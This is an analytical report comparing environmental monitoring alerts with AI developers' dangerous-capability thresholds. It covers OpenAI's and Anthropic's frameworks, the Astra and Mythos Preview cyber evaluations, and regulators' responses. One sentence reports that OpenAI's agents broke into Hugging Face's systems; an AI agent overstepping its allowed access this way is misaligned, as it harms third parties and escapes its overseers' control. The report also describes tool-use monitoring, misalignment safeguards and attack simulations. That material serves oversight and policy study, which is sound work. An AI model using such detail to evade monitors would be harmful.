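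The researchers chose 39 of 76 communities at random to join the programme, and the other 37 carried on as before. Random assignment makes this study's design stronger than that of the cloud study in Brazil.

Illegal logging, farming and coca growing threaten these forests, and the people responsible are often outsiders, according to Scientific American. A villager on patrol who finds them can confront them or report them to the authorities, but has none of IBAMA's powers.

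| Year | Estimated change in forest loss per community | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First | 8.4 hectares less | 19.4 less to 2.6 more |
| Second | 3.3 hectares less | 13.6 less to 7.0 more |

Both intervals include zero, so the programme may have had no effect. Rainforest Foundation (2021), a press release from a charity with an interest in community monitoring, led with the same results expressed as reductions of 52 and 21 percent, which makes them sound more certain. The percentages imply that a community outside the programme lost about 16 hectares a year. With losses that small and only 76 communities, a few large clearings in programme communities can hide a real effect.

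The estimate for the second year is smaller, possibly because the patrols lost their effect as the novelty wore off, but the intervals overlap so much that the effect could equally have stayed the same. Over both years and all 39 communities, the estimates add up to about 456 hectares of forest saved, with the same uncertainty.

The estimated savings were largest in the communities that faced the greatest threats, where patrols had more clearing to prevent. Slough and colleagues also surveyed residents, who had come to see the monitors as new authorities with a say over the forest. Paid patrols replaced voluntary ones, which had suffered from free riding because everyone benefits from a patrol whether or not they join it. The programme thus seems to have created some of the local authority it needed, and the payments gave particular people a reason to exercise it.

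The 39 communities received alerts, training and money together, so the design cannot separate their effects. Patrols might have done as well with money and no satellite data. To find out, researchers would need further groups that received only the alerts or only the payments.

### Free alerts across the tropics

A larger study, *The impact of near-real-time deforestation alerts across the tropics* (Moffette, Alix-Garcia and colleagues, 2021), examined the effect of the free weekly alerts on Global Forest Watch, which came without money or training. The data cover 22 countries in South America, Africa and Asia from 2011 to 2018, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison, where Moffette worked. One of her co-authors worked at the World Resources Institute, which gives the study some connection to the website it evaluates.

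In *Near Real-Time Forest Monitoring Can Decrease Deforestation*, an earlier version of the paper, Moffette, Alix-Garcia and colleagues randomly sampled forested squares, one kilometre on a side. They looked separately at whether alerts were available for a square and whether anyone had shown an interest in receiving them for that area. Availability alone made no significant difference to clearing.

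Moffette and colleagues found that subscriptions to the alerts reduced the probability of deforestation in Africa by 18 percent relative to its 2011 to 2016 average. They found no effect in South America or Asia.

Elks (2021), writing for the Thomson Reuters Foundation, reported that deforestation fell by an average of 18 percent across nine central African countries after the alerts were introduced. This implies that the launch of the system caused the fall, but the study attributes it to subscriptions. The study also found a lower probability that a given place loses forest, which is different from a smaller total area cleared.

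One plausible reason for the reduction in Africa is that the free alerts filled a larger gap there. Brazil already had DETER, so another set of satellite alerts would add little in much of the South American forest. The follow-up article *Freely available deforestation alerts can reduce emissions from land-use change* (Alix-Garcia, Shea and colleagues, 2021) links the reduction to protected areas. Clearing is prohibited in a protected area, and usually somebody is employed to enforce the rule but may not know where clearing is happening. Where clearing is legal, or where nobody is responsible for stopping it, the same alert is of little use.

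This study's sample is far larger than the Peruvian trial's 76 communities, but its evidence is weaker in one respect because recipients chose to subscribe instead of being assigned alerts at random. A park that has just hired rangers might subscribe in the same month, and the effect of the rangers' work would then look like an effect of the alerts. If subscribers instead mostly signed up for places where clearing was about to increase, the study would understate the benefit.

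### When officials measure their own pollution

The satellites behind the methane and forest alerts belong to neither the polluter nor the person clearing the land. China's air-quality system used to lack that separation. Cities supplied their own readings, and the central government judged city officials partly on pollution. An official with a bad reading could falsify it or reduce the pollution, which might mean closing a factory that paid taxes and angering its workers.

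In the early 2010s the central government began to replace this arrangement with automatic monitors that send their readings directly to Beijing. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, used the switch to measure how inaccurate the old figures had been. They used a regression discontinuity design, which compares readings just before and just after a cut-off date. There is no reason for actual pollution to jump on the day a monitor goes automatic, so a jump in reported pollution is evidence of a change in the reporting.

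Across 654 such comparisons, reported concentrations of PM10, airborne particles up to 10 micrometres wide, rose by 35 percent immediately and stayed higher. If the new readings are correct, the old ones had captured about 74 percent (1/1.35) of the pollution. Some of the gap could come from the new instruments rather than dishonesty. But underreporting was greater in poorer and more polluted cities, which is better explained by officials there having more to hide than by a uniform change of equipment. After the switch, people also searched online more often for face masks and air filters, so the old figures had apparently led some of them to buy less protection than they would have wanted.

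Accurate readings also changed what local governments did. Axbard and Deng (2024), in *Informed Enforcement*, studied new monitors whose allocation followed central government criteria. The researchers could therefore compare places that received more monitoring for administrative reasons, which reduces the risk that monitors went where officials already planned a crackdown. Monitoring increased enforcement against local firms and improved its targeting, and overall pollution fell.

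The effects came mainly from officials with performance incentives, and were stronger where the data were harder to manipulate. This suggests that the monitors worked largely by informing the officials' superiors. A city's environmental bureau may well have known which factories were dirty, but once Beijing could see the readings, an official who did nothing could lose a promotion. With MARS, a company cannot alter the satellite's reading, but in most countries nobody with power over the company requires it to respond.

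### Honest estimates that are too low

Anyone who supplies the data used to judge them, including an AI developer testing its own models, has a reason to make that data look good. An independent measurement can expose a false account. In the Argentine province of Neuquén, a MARS alert led to on-site inspections, which found that an operator had released gas without burning it, contrary to its initial reports. The operator then promised maintenance, and satellites have detected no further plumes from the site.

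A company can also report too little without falsifying anything. Many estimate their emissions by multiplying output by a standard factor, which may be far off for a particular site. At Hail Creek, an Australian coal mine, researchers working with UNEP measured methane from aircraft and found three to eight times as much as the operator had reported using a state-wide factor. They flew on only five days across 2022 and 2023 and assumed those days were typical. The operator has since revised its figures upward, and the Australian government is phasing out the state-wide method. The Salata Institute's *An audit from orbit* (2026) reports that satellite data suggest some countries also miscount their methane.

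Better measurement can make a company's methane emissions look worse. The members of UNEP's oil and gas partnership produce 43 percent of the world's oil and gas, and many are moving from generic estimates to measurements. ABC Color's *ONU* (2026), a news report on the partnership's latest results, explains that a company's recorded methane intensity can rise during this change because the company has found emissions it previously missed. A regulator that treats every such rise as a failure gives companies a reason to keep using the old estimates.

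## Developers' own capability thresholds

AI developers test their own models for dangerous abilities, much as Chinese cities once measured their own air. Some have also written down in advance what they will do about a bad result. They set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they commit to applying stated safeguards. When a model reaches a threshold, it triggers a capability alert inside the company. Most methane alerts go unread, but a capability alert is unlikely to, because the people who run the tests, read the results and have the power to act all work for the company. However, the company also judges whether it has kept its own rule.

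### How a threshold works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds in three areas where a model could plausibly cause "severe harm", defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each area has two levels. A model at the High level makes an existing danger significantly worse, and one at the Critical level creates a new kind of danger.

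| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a goal |
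| AI self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineering assistant would have in 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for example by cutting the time between model generations to a fifth of what it was in 2024 |

Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests and compares the scores with levels it set beforehand. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses requests, because attackers may find ways around refusals. It treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results and can ask for slower, more expensive evidence, such as laboratory studies. The group then judges whether the model has crossed the threshold and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees it.

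OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches its High capability threshold. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified what those safeguards should be.

Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy, which originally matched levels of capability to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Under the 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could release a model with the existing ASL-2 safeguards if the model was well below the capability thresholds. A model above a threshold needed the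 ASL-3 safeguards and a second assessment to confirm that these were enough.

### Two biology alerts in 2025

Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help someone with a basic technical background to make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic had clearly ruled out this ability for every earlier model. It said it could no longer do so for Opus 4, though it did not claim that the model had the ability.

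Part of the evidence came from a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the Opus 4 system card, people with only the internet averaged 25 percent, and people who also had the model averaged 63 percent, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic estimated that a ratio of up to 2.8 kept the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. The measured ratio was below 2.8, but each average had a margin of 13 points, so the true ratio could easily have been above 2.8.

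Most users would have noticed little difference. Anthropic added software that screened conversations in real time and blocked a narrow class of questions about such weapons. It also made the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, harder to steal, partly by limiting how quickly data could leave the systems storing them. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model released the same day, stayed under the ASL-2 safeguards.

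The safeguards took effect with the release, so there was no response lag. Anthropic must have started building them well before the final test results. Its engineers had a specification and a deadline from the policy, but the company might have built something similar without the policy, out of concern about misuse or liability.

Eight days before the release, shortly before the ASL-3 security standard applied, Anthropic also narrowed the standard to exclude theft by some employees with access to systems that process the weights. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, publicly criticised this as a quiet weakening of the requirement.

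OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a product that browses the web and operates software for its user. OpenAI treated the model as High capability in biology, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It trained the model to refuse more requests and added automated monitoring of conversations about biology.

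Here too the response began before the formal decision. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had outlined plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and additional security in June 2025, as its models approached the threshold. OpenAI's framework requires it to start work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold. The June forecast therefore probably prompted the response, with the July decision confirming a plan already under way.

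### Did AI help novices in the laboratory?

Written plans and tests don't measure manual skill. A novice can follow a model's correct explanation and still contaminate the cells. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested novices in a physical laboratory between June and August 2025, around the time of the two alerts.

The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models (77 people) or with the internet alone (76 people). The novices attempted five tasks that together resemble reverse genetics, a technique for making a virus from a copy of its genetic code. The main measure was how many completed the workflow.

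Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) did so, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

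The trial had only nine completions in total, too few to rule out a large effect. A conventional 95 percent interval calculated from these counts puts the ratio of completion rates between about 0.2 and 2.8, so AI could have nearly tripled the chance of finishing. The estimate for single tasks makes a gain that large more plausible than the raw counts do. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.4 at each of three successive steps, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by 1.4^3, or about 2.7.

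The 2025 alerts are therefore best described as precautionary. Anthropic and OpenAI said only that they could not rule out a dangerous amount of help from their models, and the trial is too small to rule it out either. The trial would be strong evidence against a claim that novices could now make a virus with a model's help, but neither company made that claim.

It also covers only part of the danger. OpenAI's biology tests follow five stages, from the idea for a weapon to its release, and a model could be more useful for planning or buying materials than for lab work. No experts took part, although one of the Critical thresholds is about them. People with more practice at questioning a model may also get more help from it.

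The age of the models is a bigger limitation. The results appeared in February 2026, and both developers have released much more capable models since the trial. The results therefore offer very little reassurance about models released in late 2026. A new trial would take months, and the models it tested would also be out of date by the time it finished.

### From High to Critical in cybersecurity

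The success rate of OpenAI's models on practice hacking challenges rose from 27 percent in August 2025 to 76 percent in November. That December, OpenAI said in *Strengthening cyber resilience* that it was planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity. On 5 February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first it treated as High in this area. It again described treating the model as High as a precaution taken without definitive evidence.

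In response to this alert, OpenAI sent customers' risky-looking requests to a less capable model, held back access for developers who wanted to build the more capable model into their own software, and started a programme in which security professionals could apply for fuller access.

Within days, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and, as a result, a new California law on AI safety. Nolan (2026) reported the dispute for Fortune in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The dispute concerned safeguards against misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The framework requires these safeguards before OpenAI widely uses a model with High cybersecurity capability inside the company. OpenAI said that the requirement applied only to models that can also act on their own over long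 periods, and that the wording was ambiguous.

The text supports the watchdog's reading. The list of required safeguards contains no such condition, and the phrase about long-range autonomy appears only in the neighbouring description of the risk. But OpenAI wrote the rule and interpreted it first, and the model was already on sale when outsiders objected.

Six months later, OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra produced the first alert at the Critical level. After several days of evaluations, the company concluded on the night of 6 August that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities, and published this conclusion the next day. It paused internal activities involving Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and strengthened protection of its weights. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)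 reported that OpenAI would also slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that on 18 August some Astra training and testing was running under the new rules, but "a significant number of workloads" were still paused. OpenAI was also monitoring every use of Astra with tools, a requirement it had added because of the 7 August finding. When the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

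On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws while taking it.

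In expert-led assessments, Astra also broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer running it. In a well-protected operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user account to full control. These results are alarming, but they cover one browser and one operating system, whereas the first Critical definition refers to "many" critical systems. OpenAI may have had further results it did not publish, or it may have used the discretion the framework allows to be cautious.

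OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, two days after the designation and 27 days after the first public alert. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called it the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. A small group of testers got the advanced cyber functions first, and wider access was to follow through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders. The version for ordinary users refused 91.5 percent of disallowed requests in a test of attempts to trick it, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other software monitored for requests that got through.

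These safeguards also inconvenienced legitimate users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI had warned that false alarms could slow, pause or stop tasks, including some unrelated to security. In ChatGPT, users might have to review a flagged action before the model continued, while a task running through a customer's own software would stop.

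OpenAI later restricted access to a model built specifically to find and exploit software flaws. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that the company released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November to a small group of vetted customers and planned to expand access within weeks. By OpenAI's account, the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. The same day, OpenAI opened the earlier GPT-5.6 Cyber to every customer in its tier for authorised attack testing.

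### How often did a threshold stop development?

All five decisions, from Claude Opus 4 to GPT-6 Cyber, led to new safeguards or restricted access. Only the Astra decision is known to have interrupted development, and only in part. This count excludes anything the companies did not disclose, such as a dropped project, and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from general release and which the next section covers.

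The difference comes largely from how the developers wrote their rules. OpenAI's High designation, like Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold, let the company continue if its safeguards were ready, and both companies prepared theirs in advance. OpenAI's rules required it to halt only at the Critical level.

OpenAI's conduct in August is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of that instruction. The 2025 framework set no standard for Critical safeguards, and OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached that level. It had not done so when the Astra results arrived. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewrite was still in progress. Meanwhile, OpenAI decided which Astra work could continue under security requirements it had just defined.

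OpenAI left most of the decision about what is safe at the Critical level until it had a valuable model waiting. However, "cannot rule out" is a weaker claim than a finding that a model is Critical, and by the time OpenAI made that finding, it had described the controls it considered sufficient.

It is also unclear how much of the interruption the threshold caused. OpenAI had paused some training, including some for Astra, after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July. It restarted its large training run on 28 August and attributed the wider slowdown to both the break-in and the Astra results. The capability alert is more clearly linked to the monitoring of every use of Astra with tools, since OpenAI dates that requirement to the 7 August finding. The company later held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the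 company needed more time to meet its safety standards and does not mention a capability threshold.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which no longer required it to pause whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. No model had yet triggered that requirement. Anthropic would now consider a delay mainly if it had a significant lead over competitors and judged the risk of catastrophe to be significant.

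Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer stops while others with weaker safeguards continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the world may end up less safe. It also said that a company could not implement some of the highest safeguards alone, and that tests often left it unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold.

In place of the pledge, Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, also provides for external review of the risk reports and separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Outside scrutiny increased somewhat in April, when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, gained the power to approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's log of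 changes. Reviewers can criticise a decision to continue but cannot reverse it.

Chris Painter, the policy director at METR, told Time magazine that he understood the change but worried that, without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually with no single moment that sets off an alarm. A fixed threshold gives a developer a definite point at which to make a decision when risk is rising gradually, even if the exact line is somewhat arbitrary.

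Anthropic's argument about competitors has some merit, because a pause by one company does not remove the danger from its rivals' models. But Anthropic can make the same argument whenever a pause is expensive, which is the only time a promise to pause matters. Anthropic never had to pause under the old pledge, since the ASL-3 safeguards were ready for Opus 4, so its record doesn't show whether it would have kept the pledge. The change may also matter outside the company because, as GovAI notes, policies like this one have served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

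In August 2026, while OpenAI was slowing down, Anthropic said its most capable models would not require a pause if the company followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

OpenAI's framework also lets the company relax its own requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the facts rigorously, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce it publicly. It must also remain more protective than the rival.

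By the end of November, OpenAI had proposed that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building systems beyond agreed levels of capability (Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). The first level would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does. OpenAI asked other leading developers to make the same commitment, citing the competitive disadvantage of pausing its most capable models in September as a reason for common standards.

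## Claude Mythos Preview and the financial regulators

Six weeks after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it withheld its most capable model from the public. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The same day, the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve met the heads of large banks to discuss the danger. Financial regulators already had rules on cyber risk that they could tighten, but over the next three months they mostly held meetings and issued guidance.

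### The announcement

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another had survived for 16 years in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The maintainers had fixed both flaws by the time Anthropic described them.

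Project Glasswing was Anthropic's plan to give defenders a head start. It gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in free usage and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. It acted as both finder and coordinator, roles that Kraprayoon and colleagues had assigned to different bodies, and also chose the defenders. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the launch partners, so most banks had to prepare for the model without being able to try it.

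Anthropic wanted to release such models to the public once it could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to try new safeguards on a less capable model first. By 6 October it was offering a successor, Mythos 5.1, to security professionals who passed its checks.

Holding the model back cost Anthropic sales, but it is less clear who deserves credit for the decision. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said on Fox News that the government's precautions included "Anthropic agreeing to hold back the public release of the model". Anthropic presented the decision as its own and said its safeguards were not ready. RTÉ's *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks*, a Reuters story, reports that the company had briefed senior officials before the announcement, so both accounts could be partly right. Anthropic announced the decision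 on the same day as the meeting with the banks, so the meeting is unlikely to have caused it.

### What the independent test found

The best check on Anthropic's claims is the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The institute first gave the model practice challenges in which it had to break into a target and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 percent of its attempts at expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

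Those challenges test one skill at a time, whereas a real attack requires many steps in the right order. AISI therefore also used a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

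Ten attempts leave the true success rate uncertain, with a conventional 95 percent confidence interval of about 7 to 65 percent. But a capability alert doesn't require a precise rate, because an attacker who can retry doesn't need a reliable tool. If each attempt independently had a 30 percent chance of success, an attacker would have about an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts (1 − 0.7^5).

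AISI's simulation had no defenders and lacked common defensive software, and the model was not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. In a real network, the first failed attempt might alert the defenders. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access to them. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, which matters most for a large bank.

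Mythos Preview failed to finish AISI's second simulation, which involves an industrial control system. It got stuck in the part of the network made up of ordinary office computers, so the failure shows little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. AISI also limited the amount of computing for each attempt, and the model was still improving when it reached the limit. An attacker able to use more computing might therefore have got further.

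In May AISI tested a newer version of the model. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported that it finished the corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10. The rise from three to six on the corporate network could be luck, since two sets of ten attempts with the same 45 percent chance of success would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The industrial result is better evidence of progress because no model had finished that simulation before, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

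### Three months of responses

The authorities' responses came in roughly this order.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | US Treasury and Federal Reserve meet bank chiefs | Talk |
| 10 April | Bank of Canada meets major banks and financial firms | Talk |
| 22 April | Group convened by the Bank of England calls the sector "prepared" | Talk |
| 15 May | Joint statement by three UK authorities | Guidance |
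| 2 June | US Executive Order 14409 | Binding on federal agencies, voluntary for AI developers |
| June | The Bank of England's group advises firms | Guidance |
| June | Financial Stability Board, an international body, consults on AI practices | Draft guidance |
| 7 July | Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* | Guidance |

The Washington meeting was arranged unusually quickly, partly by luck. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) reported that many of the executives were already in town for a trade association meeting. The chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs attended. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risk and were protecting their systems.

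American regulators could have gone further by raising the amount of capital that banks must already hold against losses from cyber attacks and other operational failures. That would have forced every bank at the meeting to respond. Bloomberg did not report that regulators demanded more capital. A private request from the Federal Reserve can still influence these banks because its examiners inspect them, but outsiders cannot tell what the banks did differently afterwards.

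Britain's Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, which the Bank of England chairs with the industry body UK Finance, met on 22 April. Bloomberg's *UK Banks 'Prepared' for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026) reported that the group had concluded the industry was prepared for the new models. The fuller statement in Insurance Journal (2026) adds that firms would need to keep following effective practices. Few British firms can have tried the model, so it is hard to see how anyone could have established preparedness in 15 days, and the statement probably calmed customers more than it informed them.

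Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, also asked Anthropic to brief members of the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from many countries. Anthropic agreed, according to *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026), a note by the law firm CMS. The briefing would let other central banks hear the company's findings directly, but it would not itself be regulatory action.

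### Guidance under existing rules

The first British text with practical instructions was the joint statement by the Bank, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE, FCA and HM Treasury publish joint statement on frontier AI models* (2026) dates it to 15 May, 38 days after Anthropic's announcement. In the text on the FCA's website, the three bodies ask boards to understand the risk and firms to fix more flaws, and faster. Firms should also know which outside software they depend on, including open-source software, and be able to recover quickly from an attack.

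The note "is not intended to introduce new expectations", according to a footnote. Taken literally, this means the three authorities responded to what they called a "step-change in capability" by repeating their existing advice.

That reading is a little unfair, because the existing rules can become stricter without a change of wording. British financial firms must plan for disruption that is "severe but plausible". In *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*, written to the chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee, Bailey (2026) argued that frontier AI raises the severity of disruption that fits that description. A bank that once planned for a slow attack on one supplier might now have to plan for a fast attack on several. The supervisor can demand a better plan without a new rule, but it has to enforce the existing one. Bailey wrote that information about individual firms'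 preparations was confidential.

The operational resilience group followed in June with guidance for firms, which warned that some models were shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack, according to Financial Institutions News' *Operational resilience group publishes frontier AI guidance* (2026). The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 7 July, then described a "significant increase" in the risks to financial stability from cyber and operational weaknesses. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee told firms not to treat frontier AI as a minor extension of the existing threat. This message was much more worrying than the one from April, in which the Bank also had a part.

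The report and Bailey's letter also describe how fixing flaws can itself do damage. When AI finds more flaws, banks have to install more repairs and do so faster. Any repair can break something, particularly when staff have less time to test it. Banks that use the same software may then have outages at the same time, even if no criminal ever uses a model like Mythos. Small firms have the fewest people to do this work, so the committee favoured shared defences that these firms could not build alone.

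By 9 July, the date of Bailey's letter, the Bank had introduced no new binding rule in response to Mythos. Bailey was answering a parliamentary committee, so he had good reason to mention any such rule. He called the response swift and comprehensive, which is a fair description of the guidance and the meetings.

More expensive measures were still under discussion. The Bank was considering whether firms should be able to rebuild critical systems from scratch in an isolated environment, known as a "bare metal rebuild", or have a stand-in service that could keep basic functions running. A consultation on managing cyber risk was also planned. Bailey expected the Treasury to name the first "critical third parties" within days. These are technology suppliers so important to finance that regulators can supervise them directly. Direct supervision matters here because a bank cannot fix a flaw in a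 supplier's software by itself.

Some of this work would have happened without Mythos. The Bank had told the Treasury Committee on 1 April, six days before Anthropic's announcement, that it was adding AI scenarios to its cyber tests. Parliament had already created the regime for critical suppliers, and the authorities had published their advice on cyber recovery in October 2025. The joint statement and the June guidance are more likely to be effects of the alert. Bailey wrote that the Bank had focused on frontier AI and cyber risk since the model's release, and both texts deal specifically with that risk.

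### Executive Order 14409

President Trump cancelled the signing of an executive order on AI and cybersecurity planned for 21 May, and signed Executive Order 14409 twelve days later. Accounts differ on how much the text changed in between. The published order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), contains only the final wording, so it does not show which account is right.

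The order is the only binding response recorded, but it assigns its duties to government agencies. Four of its tasks directly concern models like Mythos.

| Task | Who leads | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Directives and guidance to strengthen the defences of civilian agencies | Department of Homeland Security | 2 July |
| A clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury | 2 July |
| Classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities | Treasury, War and Homeland Security, with the National Security Agency (NSA) deciding which models qualify | 1 August |
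| A voluntary framework for early government access | The same three departments | 1 August |

The clearinghouse, which companies can choose to join, is meant to deal with the flood of flaws that worried the Bank of England. When several organisations scan the same software with powerful models, they may find the same flaw repeatedly and neglect others. The clearinghouse would divide up the scanning, confirm which flaws are real, decide which to repair first and help distribute the repairs.

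It resembles the coordinator that Kraprayoon and colleagues wanted, but it receives reports of flaws that a model finds in programs, which lead someone to repair those programs. Their coordinator would receive reports about the model itself, which could lead someone to restrict it.

The classified tests and the access framework cover warnings about the models themselves. The director of the NSA decides whether a model's cyber abilities make it a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask for that decision while still building the model. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before giving the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners.

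The 30 days therefore come before even a limited release. Some Glasswing partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks when Anthropic announced it, and under the framework the government would have had access before they did. However, 30 days is a maximum, and developers are not required to offer any access.

Unlike crossing one of OpenAI's or Anthropic's capability thresholds, being designated a covered frontier model also does not oblige anyone to add a safeguard. The order improves the early steps between warning and response, because officials may detect a dangerous ability sooner, verify it with their own tests and deliver the finding to the right people, but it does not give those people authority over the developer.

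Section 3(c) explicitly bars anyone from reading the section as authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause does not limit officials' powers under other laws. Later in June, the government issued an order against two newer Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

If the agencies kept to the timetable, the tests and the access framework were in place 116 days after the Mythos announcement. A missed deadline could easily go unnoticed, because the tests are classified and the order does not require a public report when an agency finishes.

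It is also unclear how much of the order was a response to Mythos. The text does not mention the model or its developer. There is decent circumstantial evidence of a link: the order's timing, its emphasis on software flaws, and its choice of the Treasury, which had called in the banks, to run the clearinghouse. A draft from before April could overturn that inference.

### Was the alarm marketing?

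Anthropic had something to gain from the alarm. A company that calls its product too dangerous to sell is also advertising how powerful it is. Glasswing gave the model to some of the world's largest technology firms, which could keep using it at a set price after their free credits ran out. The urgent meeting in Washington then brought the company a great deal of publicity.

A commercial motive does not make a claim false, and some of the claims are better supported than others. AISI confirmed that the model could carry out a long attack without human help, at least on a weakly defended network. AISI has no product to sell, so its result is hard to explain as marketing. The repaired flaws are also good evidence, because the maintainers of OpenBSD and FFmpeg could inspect them.

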